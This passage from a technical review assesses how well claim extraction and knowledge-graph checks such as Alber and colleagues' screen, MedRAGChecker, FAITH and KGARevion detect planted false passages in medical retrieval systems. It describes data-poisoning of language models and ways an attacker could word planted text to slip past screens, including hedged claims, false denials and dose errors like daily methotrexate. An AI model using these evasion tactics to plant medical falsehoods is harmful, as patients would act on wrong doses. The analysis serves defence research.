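Programs find drug names more reliably than they extract the details around them. On clinical notes from child and adolescent mental health services, *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* reports F1 scores of 0.98 for drug names, 0.92 for doses and 0.91 for frequencies. Patients' own posts are less regular, and on these *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) reports a best score of 0.97 for medication names, but between 0.19 and 0.48 for how long a side effect lasted. A document store that includes forum pages would contain many such posts.

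A system can score well on each separate field and still get many whole dose instructions wrong. Bobkova and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every field matched. On French prescriptions, language models with simple prompts got between 6% and 51% of instructions completely right. Better prompts helped, but only models with extra training on dose instructions matched the company's older system, which combined a small neural network with hand-written rules. The best arrangement used the older system first, turned to a language model when that system's confidence was low, and got 91% of instructions completely right. The language models were small or are now outdated, so the low scores probably understate what a current model can do.

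In a more recent test, *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to extract medication lists from hospital discharge summaries, and three doctors compared a sample with the original summaries. The model got 99.3% of the entries right for drugs that patients were taking on admission and 97.2% for drugs prescribed at discharge. The whole admission list was right for 95.4% of patients, and the whole discharge list for 84.8%. These figures exclude the 19% of admission entries and 24% of discharge entries that the doctors considered ambiguous, often because the summary omitted a tablet's strength.

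In one error, the model recorded one dose per day of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the summary specified a single dose. The same kind of error would turn a correct passage about weekly methotrexate into a dangerous claim, which the check would then flag. A program that only tests the record's format can't catch this error, since "1 per day" is a valid frequency.

Discharge summaries put drugs in lists, whereas an article may give the drug in one paragraph and the dose in another. Guidelines fall in between. The review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* mentions an older rule-based program that scored above 70% on details such as dosage in guideline text, and describes more mixed results for language models.

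### Negation and hedged wording

Good medical writing often uses negation. A patient leaflet may warn, "Do not take methotrexate every day", and software that missed "do not" would extract the same dose claim as from the planted passage. Articles that correct a myth are especially likely to be misread, because they usually repeat the false claim before rejecting it. A filter that misread them would remove some of the passages best able to counter a planted one.

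Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, measured how well models handle negation and hedging in sentences about genetic variants and traits. The models had to decide whether a sentence reported an association, denied one, or left the matter open. OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 0.89 on single sentences and 0.82 on whole abstracts. Judging whether a stated association was weak, moderate or strong was much harder: the best score was 0.60, from a model with extra training, and o1 scored 0.38. Scores might differ for drug advice, since genetics papers have their own phrasing, but degrees of certainty are probably difficult there too.

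Context is also hard to extract in full. *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (2025) tested older, smaller models on medication changes in health records. The best F1 was 0.94 for finding the drugs, but 0.31 for getting every aspect of a change's context right, such as whether the change had already happened and how certain the writer was.

An attacker can hedge a dangerous claim so that the database doesn't strictly contradict it. "Some specialists now find that 15 mg daily may be well tolerated" is a claim about what some specialists find, which can be true even if the database lists weekly dosing. But a model that read the sentence could still recommend daily doses. It seems safer to record the hedge in its own field and check the underlying dose anyway.

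### How errors multiply

If the steps fail independently, the chance that a claim gets through all of them without an error is the product of their success rates. The first column below uses scores from the studies above, except for the splitting rate, which is a guess. The second column assumes an easier case, with common drugs and plainly written text. The results are only rough, because F1 is not exactly a probability and the scores come from different kinds of text.

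| Step | Using published scores | Easier case (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Split off the claim correctly | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Find both names | 0.97² = 0.94 | 0.98² = 0.96 |
| Link both names | 0.806² = 0.65 | 0.96² = 0.92 |
| Choose the relation | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Keep negation | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| All steps correct | 0.32 | 0.74 |

Errors are not fully independent, because a badly written sentence tends to cause several at once. Excluding ambiguous entries, the discharge lists studied by Schwethelm and colleagues had about eight drugs each, so independent errors would leave 0.972⁸, or 80%, of the lists entirely correct. The actual figure was 84.8%, about five percentage points higher.

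A check has several chances to catch a passage that contains several falsehoods. In the easier case, the probability that at least one of the four false methotrexate claims is extracted correctly is 1 − 0.26⁴, or more than 99%. The probability falls to 74% if the attacker plants only one falsehood among true statements. Both figures are upper limits on how often a check of correctly extracted claims can catch the passage, because the reference source must also cover the claim and the software must detect the contradiction.

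The same errors affect harmless passages. Most garbled claims will probably match nothing in the database and come back as "not covered". But if one in ten contradicted an entry, 2.6% of true claims would look false in the easier case, and about 23% of harmless passages with ten claims each would contain at least one such claim. Comparing each contradicted claim with its original sentence before acting on it would remove some of these false alarms and take little extra time, because most claims would not need it.

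## Looking claims up in a knowledge graph

The simplest way to check a triple is to see whether a knowledge graph contains it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a screen that works this way in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. To study the effect of false text in training data, they trained small language models (1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters) on a general text collection with some false medical articles mixed in. They then prompted the models with the name of a drug, disease or procedure followed by a word such as "treatment" or "risks", and people judged whether the resulting text was harmful. The screen was therefore scored on text that models generated, not on retrieved passages.

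NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data raised the risk of harm, and that common benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. Alber and colleagues tried three ordinary remedies. They told a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and trained a poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had no training in following instructions or using retrieved text, so a current chat model might respond better.

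### How the screen works

1. GPT-4 extracts triples from the text. Its prompt asks for a few reliable triples rather than many doubtful ones.
2. MedCPT, an encoder trained on records of PubMed searches, finds the concepts and relations in the graph that are closest to those in each triple. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
3. If a concept or relation has an exact match, within a small tolerance, the screen ignores the merely similar ones.
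4. The screen looks for the matched triple in the graph. If the triple is there, the claim counts as true. If it is absent, the screen flags the claim.
5. If the relation contains a negation such as "does not treat", the screen reverses the verdict.

The graph is BIOS, which software built from PubMed text. Yu (2022) presents this method as a viable alternative to expert curation. The full graph has millions of concepts and triples, but Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. They used MedCPT to match any synonym in a passage to the name they kept.

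They did not test PrimeKG or several similar graphs, reasoning that most published graphs focus on genomics and other basic science. Excluding PrimeKG seems a little hasty, because it separates indications from contraindications and off-label uses.

The extraction prompt also limits what the screen can catch, because it instructs GPT-4 to omit vague relations and generic terms such as "a medication" unless the text identifies them. This avoids many pointless lookups, but a planted sentence such as "modern treatments are gentle enough for expectant mothers" might produce no triple.

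Suppose the claims in the planted methotrexate passage from the previous section reach a graph that contains the standard facts about treatments, interactions, contraindications and diagnosis, but no doses. The screen would flag both the false claim that adults take 15 mg every day and the correct dose of 15 mg a week, because the graph has no triple for either. The claims about Bactrim and rheumatoid factor could pass, because they might match the graph's true entries for "interacts with" and "may diagnose".

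If one failed triple is enough to flag a passage, the screen would still flag this one because of the dose. But it would also flag an accurate patient leaflet that gave the weekly dose.

### Reversing negated claims

Negated claims are hard to look up because a knowledge graph mostly contains positive links. Early in their work, Alber and colleagues found that the encoder tended to match negative relations to their positive counterparts. For example, it matched "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) to "aspirin, may treat, haemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such triple, so the screen flagged a correct warning. To address this, they use spaCy, a language-processing library, to detect the negation, and then reverse the result. The positive claim counts as false because it is absent from the graph, so the negated claim counts as true.

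This works well for aspirin, but the reversal also means that the screen treats a missing entry as support for a denial. Suppose a planted passage claims that a drug does not cause liver damage, and the graph has no entry for that side effect. The screen looks up "drug, may cause, liver damage", finds nothing, reverses the verdict and passes the claim. False reassurance would be easiest to plant about rare or newly discovered side effects, because the graph is most likely to lack those.

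The remedy also depends on how the writer words the negation. A program that looks for negating words, such as the "not" in "does not treat", might miss "is ineffective for" and fail to reverse the verdict.

### Relations that exclude each other

The relation in a claim rarely has the same wording as one in the graph, so the screen ranks the graph's relations by how close they are to the claim's. The ranking can include relations with opposite meanings. For the claim that methotrexate is suitable in pregnancy, "may treat" might rank first and "contraindication" a little lower. If the screen accepted a match on either relation, it would count the claim as true because the graph lists pregnancy as a contraindication for methotrexate.

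Alber and colleagues wrote a rule to prevent this. For each of about ten relations, they listed the other relations that cannot hold between the same two concepts. When "may treat" ranks first, the rule removes "contraindication", "may cause" and four other relations from the rest of the ranking. The pregnancy claim would then have no match, so the screen would flag it.

They left this rule out of their final version because someone has to write each exclusion by hand, which would be impractical for a graph with many relations. Leaving it out barely changed F1 for triples in their tests (0.804 without the rule and 0.805 with it).

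The exclusions are also too strict for medicine. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms and can cause them. Aspirin helps prevent strokes caused by clots, but doctors avoid it in strokes caused by bleeding, so a graph with a single entry for "stroke" could reasonably contain both relations.

Still, a list of incompatible relations would let a program report contradicted claims separately from those the graph doesn't cover. The screen flags both in the same way.

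### What the tests found

The rows marked "arithmetic" in this table are not in the study. They follow from its published figures, with small rounding errors.

| | Passages | Triples | Simulated triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.919 | 0.813 | 0.988 |
| Precision | 0.803 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.781 | 0.724 | 0.994 |
| F1 | 0.857 | 0.805 | 0.993 |
| Share that is harmful (arithmetic) | 71% | 70% | about 50% |
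| Specificity (arithmetic) | 44% | 52% | about 100% |
| F1 from flagging everything (arithmetic) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The recall of 91.9% for passages is the figure that NYU Langone quotes, and it sounds impressive. Specificity gives a less favourable picture.

To derive it, let h be the share of passages that are harmful. The screen misses 8.1% of them, or 0.081h of all passages, and catches the other 0.919h. Its precision is 80.3%, so there are 0.197/0.803, or 0.245, false alarms for each catch, which comes to 0.225h of all passages. Misses and false alarms together are 0.306h. Accuracy is 78.1%, so errors make up 21.9% of all passages, and h is 0.219/0.306, or about 71%.

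Out of 1,000 passages, about 715 would be harmful and 285 harmless. The screen would flag 657 of the harmful ones and 161 of the harmless ones. It would pass only 124 of the 285 harmless passages, a specificity of about 44%.

With so many harmful passages, a high F1 is easy to get. A program that flagged every passage would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83. The screen's F1 of 0.857 is only slightly better. On triples, flagging everything would score about 82%, which is higher than the screen's 80.5%.

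The screen still has some value. F1 doesn't count harmless passages correctly left unflagged, and the screen does separate the two groups somewhat, flagging 92% of harmful passages and 56% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 78.1%, compared with 71% for flagging everything. But using it to filter a document store would do a lot of damage, because it would discard more than half of the harmless text.

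The simulated triples are a much easier test. Alber and colleagues sampled true triples directly from the graph, then shuffled their parts to create false ones that were not in it, so a claim was true exactly when the graph contained it. The result shows that the lookup works when claims use the graph's own names and the graph is complete, but neither condition holds for real text.

The study also has results for manual extraction, where people, rather than GPT-4, presumably wrote the triples. Better extraction might remove most of the false alarms, since the same arithmetic gives a specificity for passages of 78% with manual extraction and 44% with GPT-4. F1 alone would make extraction errors look like a minor problem, because manual extraction raised it only from 0.805 to 0.833 for triples and from 0.857 to 0.865 for passages.

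However, the manual passage figures also imply that about 50% of the passages were harmful, not 71%. The two rows may come from different test sets, or one of the numbers may be wrong. If 71% of the passages had been harmful, the manual row's precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 79%, not the published 85.5%, and a specificity of only about 45%. It is therefore unclear how much improving extraction would help.

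### What each part contributes

Alber and colleagues also measured how the triple results changed as they added each part of the algorithm. Specificity is again arithmetic.

| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic lookup | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.771 | 56% |
| With negation reversed | 0.740 | 0.824 | 0.779 | 63% |
| With exact matches given priority (final version) | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.804 | 52% |
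| With incompatible relations removed | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 52% |

Reversing negation reduced false alarms, as expected if it stopped correct warnings like the one about aspirin from being flagged. Recall fell by 0.006. Some false denials may have begun to pass because the graph lacked the facts they denied, but the change is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Giving exact matches priority helped the screen catch more harmful triples, because a near match could no longer get a false claim accepted, but the screen also flagged more harmless ones. F1 rose because most of the test triples were harmful. On a mostly truthful collection, the version without this step might well be better.

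The choice of encoder mainly affected false alarms. On passages, recall was 0.919 with MedCPT and 0.928 with both BERT, a general-purpose model, and BioClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes. Specificity was about 44% with MedCPT, 20% with BioClinicalBERT and 17% with BERT. Alber and colleagues suspect that the weaker encoders mostly match similar strings of letters, whereas MedCPT captures more of the meaning. All three encoders are small by current standards, and the team left finding a better one to later work.

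Results were even worse when the UMLS replaced BIOS. On passages, recall rose to 0.945 but specificity fell to about 8%, so the screen flagged nearly everything. Its F1 of 0.818 is slightly below the 0.83 from flagging every passage. The UMLS has many links between synonyms, but Alber and colleagues found few of the clinical links they needed. For example, they found no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. They estimated that the UMLS contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relations in the test. The triple figures imply that about 54% of the triples were harmful for the UMLS and 70% for BIOS, another sign that the rows may not share one test set.

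### Treating absence as falsehood

The UMLS result shows why recall is misleading for this kind of screen. When a missing triple counts as harmful, the graph with fewer useful facts flags more falsehoods, and an empty graph would have a recall of 100% because it would flag every claim, true or false.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that is not in the database is false, so a screen would flag every claim it could not find. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider this assumption reasonable for a company's list of employees, because the company knows everyone who works there. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement could be true or false. This fits medicine better, but a database with only positive facts can then never show that a claim is false, so the screen would flag nothing.

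BIOS is unlikely to be complete enough for the closed-world assumption. Knowledge bases have gaps because their sources are incomplete, some documents are inaccessible, and extraction software misses facts. Razniewski and colleagues report that the best models found only 75% of the relations in one popular extraction test. A graph that software extracted from papers could therefore lack many facts those papers plainly state, as well as anything discovered since the graph was built.

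A compromise is to assume completeness only for certain relations. One version is the partial completeness assumption, which treats the list of answers for a subject and relation as complete if the database has at least one. This works well for a drug's active ingredients. Bactrim has exactly two, so a claim that it contains a third contradicts the graph. The assumption works much less well for treatments, because methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and several cancers, and a graph might list only one or two of these.

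Software can also estimate where a database is complete. Razniewski and colleagues combine several weak signals, such as whether a subject is well known and whether its list of answers has stopped growing. On two general knowledge bases, their method reached an F1 of 90% to 100% for nine of ten relations. Completeness was easy to estimate for relations with only one or a few answers, such as a person's birthplace, but hard for marriages. Side effects may be harder still, because nobody seems likely to compile a final list of them.

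A person could also certify that a particular list is complete. For example, a pharmacist could confirm that the graph contains every contraindication on methotrexate's current label. A program could then treat a contraindication's absence from the graph as evidence that the label doesn't list it, while still treating a missing use as "not covered". This takes work, but a hospital could begin with the drugs that do the most harm when used incorrectly.

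*KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles gaps in the graph differently. It asks a language model for triples that might help answer a medical question, then reviews them against a knowledge graph. If either concept in a triple has no match in the graph, the system labels the triple "incomplete knowledge" and keeps it. If both concepts match, a model trained on the graph judges whether the triple is true, and the system removes the triple only if the model rejects it. Unlike a lookup, this model can accept a plausible link that the graph lacks.

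Su and colleagues report that the review step improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 9%. This seems to be a relative gain, since their results for seven question sets show an average rise of about 3.5 percentage points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Llama 3.1. The study tested triples that the system's own language model produced, not planted ones. A filter that kept every unmatched triple would risk letting invented drugs through, as VeriSim's rule for vague claims does.

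FAITH, a program by Zhou and colleagues, can score a claim even when the graph has no direct link between the claim's two concepts. It finds the shortest path between them and scores how well that path supports the claim. The score starts with the average similarity between the relations along the path and the relation in the claim. It falls as the path gets longer, and falls further if the path passes through very general concepts, which connect to so many others that a link through them is weak evidence. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests a contradiction.

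FAITH used the UMLS, which performed badly in direct lookups. On answers to 16 medical questions, its scores correlated with the ratings of 20 clinicians at 0.696. Indirect paths may therefore recover some information that a search for a single triple misses, although a correlation with ratings of whole answers doesn't measure the share of false claims that FAITH catches. The claim that clinicians judged most incorrect in an answer was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, but FAITH's F1 for identifying the exact claim was only 0.62.

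Scoring relations by similarity is also risky because "indication" and "contraindication" are similar words with opposite meanings. Zhou and colleagues rely on an encoder to give the two words different enough embeddings. Alber and colleagues' early trouble with "treats" and "does not treat" suggests that the encoder's ability to separate such opposites needs careful testing.

### From generated text to retrieved passages

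Alber and colleagues' screen would work unchanged on a retrieved passage, since none of its steps depends on who wrote the text, but it is much less likely to achieve the same scores.

One reason is length. The passage results fit a rule that flags a passage when any of its triples fails, because recall is higher for passages than for triples and specificity is lower. If errors were independent, a specificity of 52% per triple would give a harmless passage with five triples only a 4% chance of getting through. The actual specificity for passages was 44%, which suggests that the test passages contained few triples or that errors clustered in some of them. A textbook page could easily contain dozens of claims.

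Most document stores would also have a far smaller share of harmful text than the 71% in this test, so most flags would be false alarms.

An attacker can also word a planted passage in ways this screen handles badly, such as vague statements, false denials of obscure facts, or true triples with a wrong dose attached. But the attacker may not know which graph the system uses, and even a careful attacker may need to state the false claim plainly for the answering model to repeat it.

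Another mismatch is that the reviewers marked text as harmful or harmless, while the screen tests whether a triple is in the graph. A planted passage can be false without looking dangerous, for example when it promotes an expensive drug that has no advantage over a cheap one.

Looking up fewer claims would reduce false alarms. Edemacu and colleagues use a small language model to draft the answer each retrieved text would lead to, then use the draft to find related words in the text. A medical screen could draft an answer in the same way and look up only the claims that the draft relies on. If that reduced the number of triples from five to two, the chance that a harmless passage passed the screen would rise from 4% to about 27%, under the same assumption of independent errors. That is still too low for most uses, so the lookup would also have to improve.

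## Combining the graph's verdict with the text's

A lookup that flags every missing triple does not distinguish a claim that conflicts with everything known about a drug from one that nobody has added to the graph yet. A graded score can separate these cases, and the developer can choose how low a score must be before the system discards a passage. A program can also weigh the score against other evidence, such as how well the retrieved passages support the claim.

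MedRAGChecker, which weighs its evidence this way, checks the finished answers of a RAG system, mainly to find statements that the retrieved passages do not support. It is not designed to detect planted passages, and its method of combining evidence works badly against them.

### How MedRAGChecker scores a claim

1. Small language models, trained to imitate GPT-4.1, reduce the answer to triples. Negation, uncertainty and conditions go into the relation, as in "Drug A, is not recommended for, Condition B".
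2. Four small models compare each claim with the retrieved passages. They label it "entail" (the text supports it), "contradict" or "neutral", with a probability for each label.
3. The program links the claim to DRKG, the drug-repurposing graph.
4. TransE, a method for predicting missing links, scores how plausible the triple is.
5. The program combines the text score and the graph score, and counts the claim as supported if the result reaches a threshold.

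The text comparison is weakest at detecting contradictions, which is what a defence most needs it to do. The four models together agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of labels, but their F1 for contradictions was only 0.41. GPT-4.1's labels are also an unreliable standard for questions from the public. GPT-4o matched them 96.2% of the time on PubMedQA, which uses research abstracts, but only 32.1% on MedRedQA, which uses medical questions from Reddit.

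The linking step compares spellings and does not use an ontology to match synonyms. When annotators reviewed a sample of 100 linked claims, the subject was right in 78%, the object in 76% and the relation in 89.2%. The graph score is meaningful only if all three are right, so at most 76% of the links were usable, and about 53% if the errors were independent. Many claims also lack a matching pair of concepts in the graph. In one model's answers to PubMedQA questions, DRKG had matching concepts for 83% of claims but a matching pair for only 49%.

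### Turning a distance into a score

TransE represents each concept and each relation as a vector, or embedding. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for triples in the graph, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's vector. The distance between them, d = ‖subject + relation − object‖, measures how badly a triple fits. TransE can score even a triple that is missing from the graph, as long as the graph contains its subject, relation and object.

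The disadvantage is that a false claim about one drug can score well because it is true of a similar drug. Aspirin and ibuprofen share many links, so TransE will probably give them similar vectors. Aspirin helps prevent another heart attack in people who have had one, whereas ibuprofen tends to raise the risk. The false triple "ibuprofen prevents heart attacks" could still get a good score, and an attacker is likely to choose a plausible falsehood like this. When Zhou and colleagues compared TransE with their own method, TransE gave the answers of five models similar scores on average, even though the models differed in ability.

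The program converts the distance d into a number between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to −d. Since a distance is never negative, the result can't exceed 0.5, the value for a triple that fits perfectly (d = 0). A distance of 1 gives 0.27, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05.

MedRAGChecker's developers therefore rescale the scores. They find the lowest and highest graph scores among a set of development claims, then calculate

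rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If the development scores ran from 0.02 to 0.42, a claim with a raw score of 0.32 would get a rescaled score of 0.75. This means that the claim's raw score lies three-quarters of the way up the range of development scores, not that the claim has a 75% chance of being true. The program keeps every rescaled score slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 because the next step can't handle either extreme.

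### Joining the two scores

The log-odds of a score x is logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). It is 0 when x is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. MedRAGChecker takes a weighted sum of the two log-odds,

logit(combined) = w × logit(text) + (1 − w) × logit(graph),

where w is the text weight, and converts the result back to a score between 0 and 1.

This formula makes the rescaling necessary because the log-odds of σ(−d) is −d, which is never positive. An unscaled graph score could therefore never count in a claim's favour. With a text weight of 0.7, even a perfect fit in the graph would lower a text score of 0.95 to 0.89. The developers also found that without rescaling, verdicts changed sharply as they varied the weight.

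### What adding the graph changed

The developers ran the checker with and without the graph on four small medical models' answers to questions from four collections. They did this once with GPT-4.1 comparing claims with the text and once with the small models making the comparison. The table covers only claims that the program could link to DRKG. Each cell gives the percentage from text alone, then the percentage with the graph.

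| Answers written by | Text checked by | Supported | Contradicted | Safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | GPT-4.1 | 70.1 → 75.6 | 21.8 → 18.6 | 29.9 → 24.4 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 70.2 → 77.0 | 18.1 → 23.0 | 29.8 → 17.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 58.2 → 66.8 | 20.6 → 33.2 | 41.8 → 23.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | GPT-4.1 | 23.2 → 22.2 | 38.8 → 77.8 | 76.8 → 67.3 |
| Med-Qwen2-7B | Small models | 62.3 → 68.6 | 20.7 → 10.4 | 19.6 → 12.6 |
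| Med42-Llama3-8B | Small models | 67.3 → 58.4 | 24.3 → 25.7 | 28.9 → 19.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | Small models | 52.7 → 59.6 | 14.6 → 27.3 | 29.0 → 27.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | Small models | 15.3 → 21.3 | 57.3 → 73.4 | 63.2 → 54.3 |

The rate of safety errors fell in every row, but the share of contradicted claims rose for three of the four models with both kinds of checker. Some of that rise may come from a change in how the program counts. With GPT-4.1 and the graph, the supported and contradicted shares for those three models add up to exactly 100%, whereas GPT-4.1 had left 11.7% of Med42's claims neutral when it used the text alone. The combined version seems to count every unsupported claim as contradicted. The small models' figures don't add up to 100%, so their rise needs another explanation.

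A fall in safety errors isn't necessarily an improvement. The answers were the same with and without the graph, so the fall shows only that the checker flagged fewer claims. Whether it was right to flag fewer depends on which claims were true, which the table doesn't show.

The developers tested this more directly in a human study, in which annotators judged claims whose verdict had changed when the graph was added. The text-only checker agreed with the annotators 63.4% of the time, and the combined checker 69.8%. F1, averaged over the labels, rose from 59.2% to 64.7%.

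These figures seem inconsistent with the description of the sample. If two versions of a checker give different verdicts on a claim, they can't both be right, so their accuracies on such claims can't add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 133.2%. The figures may include claims whose verdict stayed the same. The paper also reports "corrected flips" of 31%. If that is the share of changed verdicts that went from wrong to right, most of the changes did not fix an error.

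The annotators also had to judge each claim only from the retrieved passages. This is a fair test of whether an answer matches its sources. But if someone planted a passage containing a false claim, an annotator following the instructions would mark the claim as supported, and a checker that correctly rejected it would be scored as wrong.

### When the passage is planted

The graph can help when the checker misreads an honest passage. In the developers' aspirin example, the retrieved text includes a warning to avoid aspirin in children with viral infections. The text checker missed the warning and gave a score of 0.93 to the claim that aspirin is recommended for them. Adding the graph reduced the score to 0.20. (The example gives the graph score as −0.70, which has no log-odds, so it must use a different formula.)

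A planted passage supports its false claim, so even an error-free checker gives the claim a high text score. Suppose the text score is 0.95 and the rescaled graph score is 0.20. Their log-odds are 2.94 and −1.39. With a text weight of 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.7 × 2.94 − 0.3 × 1.39 = 1.64, which converts to a combined score of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would count the false claim as supported.

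| Text weight | Combined score | Graph score needed to bring the claim below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | below 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | below 0.22 |

At a weight of 0.7, the graph's verdict can almost never override the text's. It can do so only because the program lets rescaled scores fall below 0.01.

A lower text weight catches this claim but also rejects true claims with low graph scores. A harmless passage supports its own claims just as strongly as a planted one does, so a true claim would also have a text score of about 0.95. If every claim has roughly the same text score, only the graph score can separate true from false, and changing the weight only moves the cut-off for the graph score. At a weight of 0.3, the program would reject every claim with a graph score below about 0.22. It would do no better than a program that used the graph alone with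 that cut-off.

Tuning the text's weight on ordinary data will probably make the combined verdict less reliable under attack. When none of the passages is deliberately false, the text is a good guide to whether a claim is true, so the best weight for ordinary questions is likely to be too high for a question under attack.

An attacker can exploit claims outside the graph's coverage even more easily. MedRAGChecker has no usable graph score for these claims, so it relies on the text alone. DRKG is a poor source for doses, so the planted claim that adults take 15 mg of methotrexate every day could be labeled "supported" instead of "not covered" because the planted passage states it.

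One partial remedy is to compare each claim only with the other retrieved passages. This removes the circularity if the attacker planted a single text, but PoisonedRAG planted five per question, and they can support one another. Accurate passages among the results help only if the checker handles disagreement well. MedRAGChecker's prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to choose "entail" if at least one passage supports the claim and "contradict" if at least one states the opposite, but gives no rule for when both are true.

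It seems better to keep the graph's result separate from the text's. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek) breaks an answer into triples, checks each one against both the retrieved text and a biomedical graph, then highlights which statements have support and a correct source. In a defence against planted passages, the most suspicious combination is a claim that the text strongly supports and the graph contradicts. Averaging the two results gives such a claim a middling or even high score. A new finding can produce the same combination, so the system should look for further evidence before it discards the passage.

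Another way to combine sources is to consult the structured one only when the model is unsure. *Rethinking LLM Verification* does this for multiple-choice medical questions, using an ontology whenever the model abstains. With GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on whole questions rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. This approach avoids many lookups, and in that test the model's abstentions were a useful sign of real uncertainty. It would work poorly against planted false evidence, because the models Mo and colleagues tested showed little extra uncertainty when the prompt contained false trial reports, so the system might never consult the ontology.

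### Scoring paths through the graph

FAITH, the path-scoring program from Zhou and colleagues, avoids the circularity because it does not use the retrieved text as evidence. For a direct link between a claim's two concepts, the score is

score = S × u,

where S is the similarity between the link's relation and the claim's relation, and u measures how closely the two relations are associated in the graph. If the path goes through one intermediate concept, the score becomes

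score = S / (e^(100 × PR)/u₁ + 1/u₂).

Here S is the average similarity over both links, u₁ and u₂ are the values of u for each link, and PR is the intermediate concept's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph.

Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A path through an obscure concept, with a PageRank near 0, scores 0.4. If the concept's PageRank is 0.01, the score drops to about 0.22. The UMLS edition in the study has 3.4 million concepts, so the average PageRank is about 0.0000003. The PageRank penalty therefore matters only for extremely general concepts.

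Everything in the formula except S is positive, so a claim gets a negative score only if its relation differs enough from those on the path to make S negative. Opposites such as "indication" and "contraindication" may still have a positive similarity, so a filter should probably check for low scores rather than only negative ones.

The evidence for FAITH is better than for most such methods, though the clinical part is small. Twenty clinicians each rated five answers, and each answer was rated by at least two clinicians, so the correlation of 0.696 between FAITH's scores and their ratings comes from at most 50 answers. With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.8. BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.081. On summaries of clinical trials, FAITH's correlation with expert ratings was 0.61.

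Two further tests are closer to checking planted claims. Zhou and colleagues scored 750 claims from HealthFC and 300 from BEAR-FACT, two collections of health claims marked true or false, and the scores of true and false claims clearly differed. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase each model answer ten times. FAITH's scores varied by only about 1.4% of their average, so an attacker would gain little by rearranging sentences. But an attacker could also change the medical terms, which the paraphrases kept unchanged.

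A low FAITH score could also trigger a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the lowest-scoring 5% to 50% of GPT-4o's answers to MedQA questions, accuracy on the rest improved more than when they withheld the answers the model was least certain about. This is encouraging for a defence, because a planted passage can make a model confident without changing the graph.

To check passages, FAITH would need to combine claim scores differently. It scores a whole text by averaging over the claims it can check. If nine true claims score 0.6 and a planted false one scores −0.4, the average is 0.5, and the passage looks accurate. Claims with unmatched terms are left out of the average, so a falsehood about an unlisted drug would not lower it. A filter would do better to act on the lowest-scoring claim and report the unmatched ones separately.

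The method also depends on the graph's quality. When Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the concepts or added 20% more links as noise, performance fell. An attacker who could plant links in the graph would choose them deliberately, and one false link might create a short path between two concepts.

### Training a model on the graph

KGARevion combines language and graph information in one model. Su and colleagues use TransE to create a vector for each entity and relation in the graph. For each triple, a small network adjusts the three vectors to fit a written description of the relation, and the adjusted vectors go at the start of the language model's prompt. They then train the model to answer "True" or "False" for each triple.

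To answer a multiple-choice question, the system generates triples for each option separately, which reduces the effect of option order. The trained model then reviews the triples. The system revises any that the model rejects and resubmits them, up to a fixed number of rounds, then answers using the triples that remain.

Su and colleagues compared the system with 15 others and report accuracy gains of 5.2% on medical question sets and 10.4% on three new sets called MedDDx. In the 1,769 MedDDx questions, the wrong options are the three concepts closest in meaning to the right answer. This is relevant to planted claims because an attacker will also choose a falsehood that resembles the truth. However, the questions come from STaRK-Prime, a collection built on PrimeKG, so a system trained on that graph would have an advantage.

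The review model is not given the retrieved passages, so a planted passage can't directly influence its verdict. A developer who submitted triples from a passage to the same model would have to remove the revision step, because a filter should report false claims rather than replace them with better ones. The method also has no text weight to adjust, which removes one source of error but makes it harder to tell how much a verdict depends on the graph and how much on what the language model learned in training.

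KGARevion groups the triples it could not match to the graph with those that passed review, so the answering step treats both as verified. For triples from a retrieved passage, it would be safer to keep the "not covered" label until the system decides what to do with the passage.

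## Checking dosages

A dose can be right for one disease or patient and dangerous for another. A plain triple can't record these conditions or the difference between 15 mg a week and 15 mg a day.

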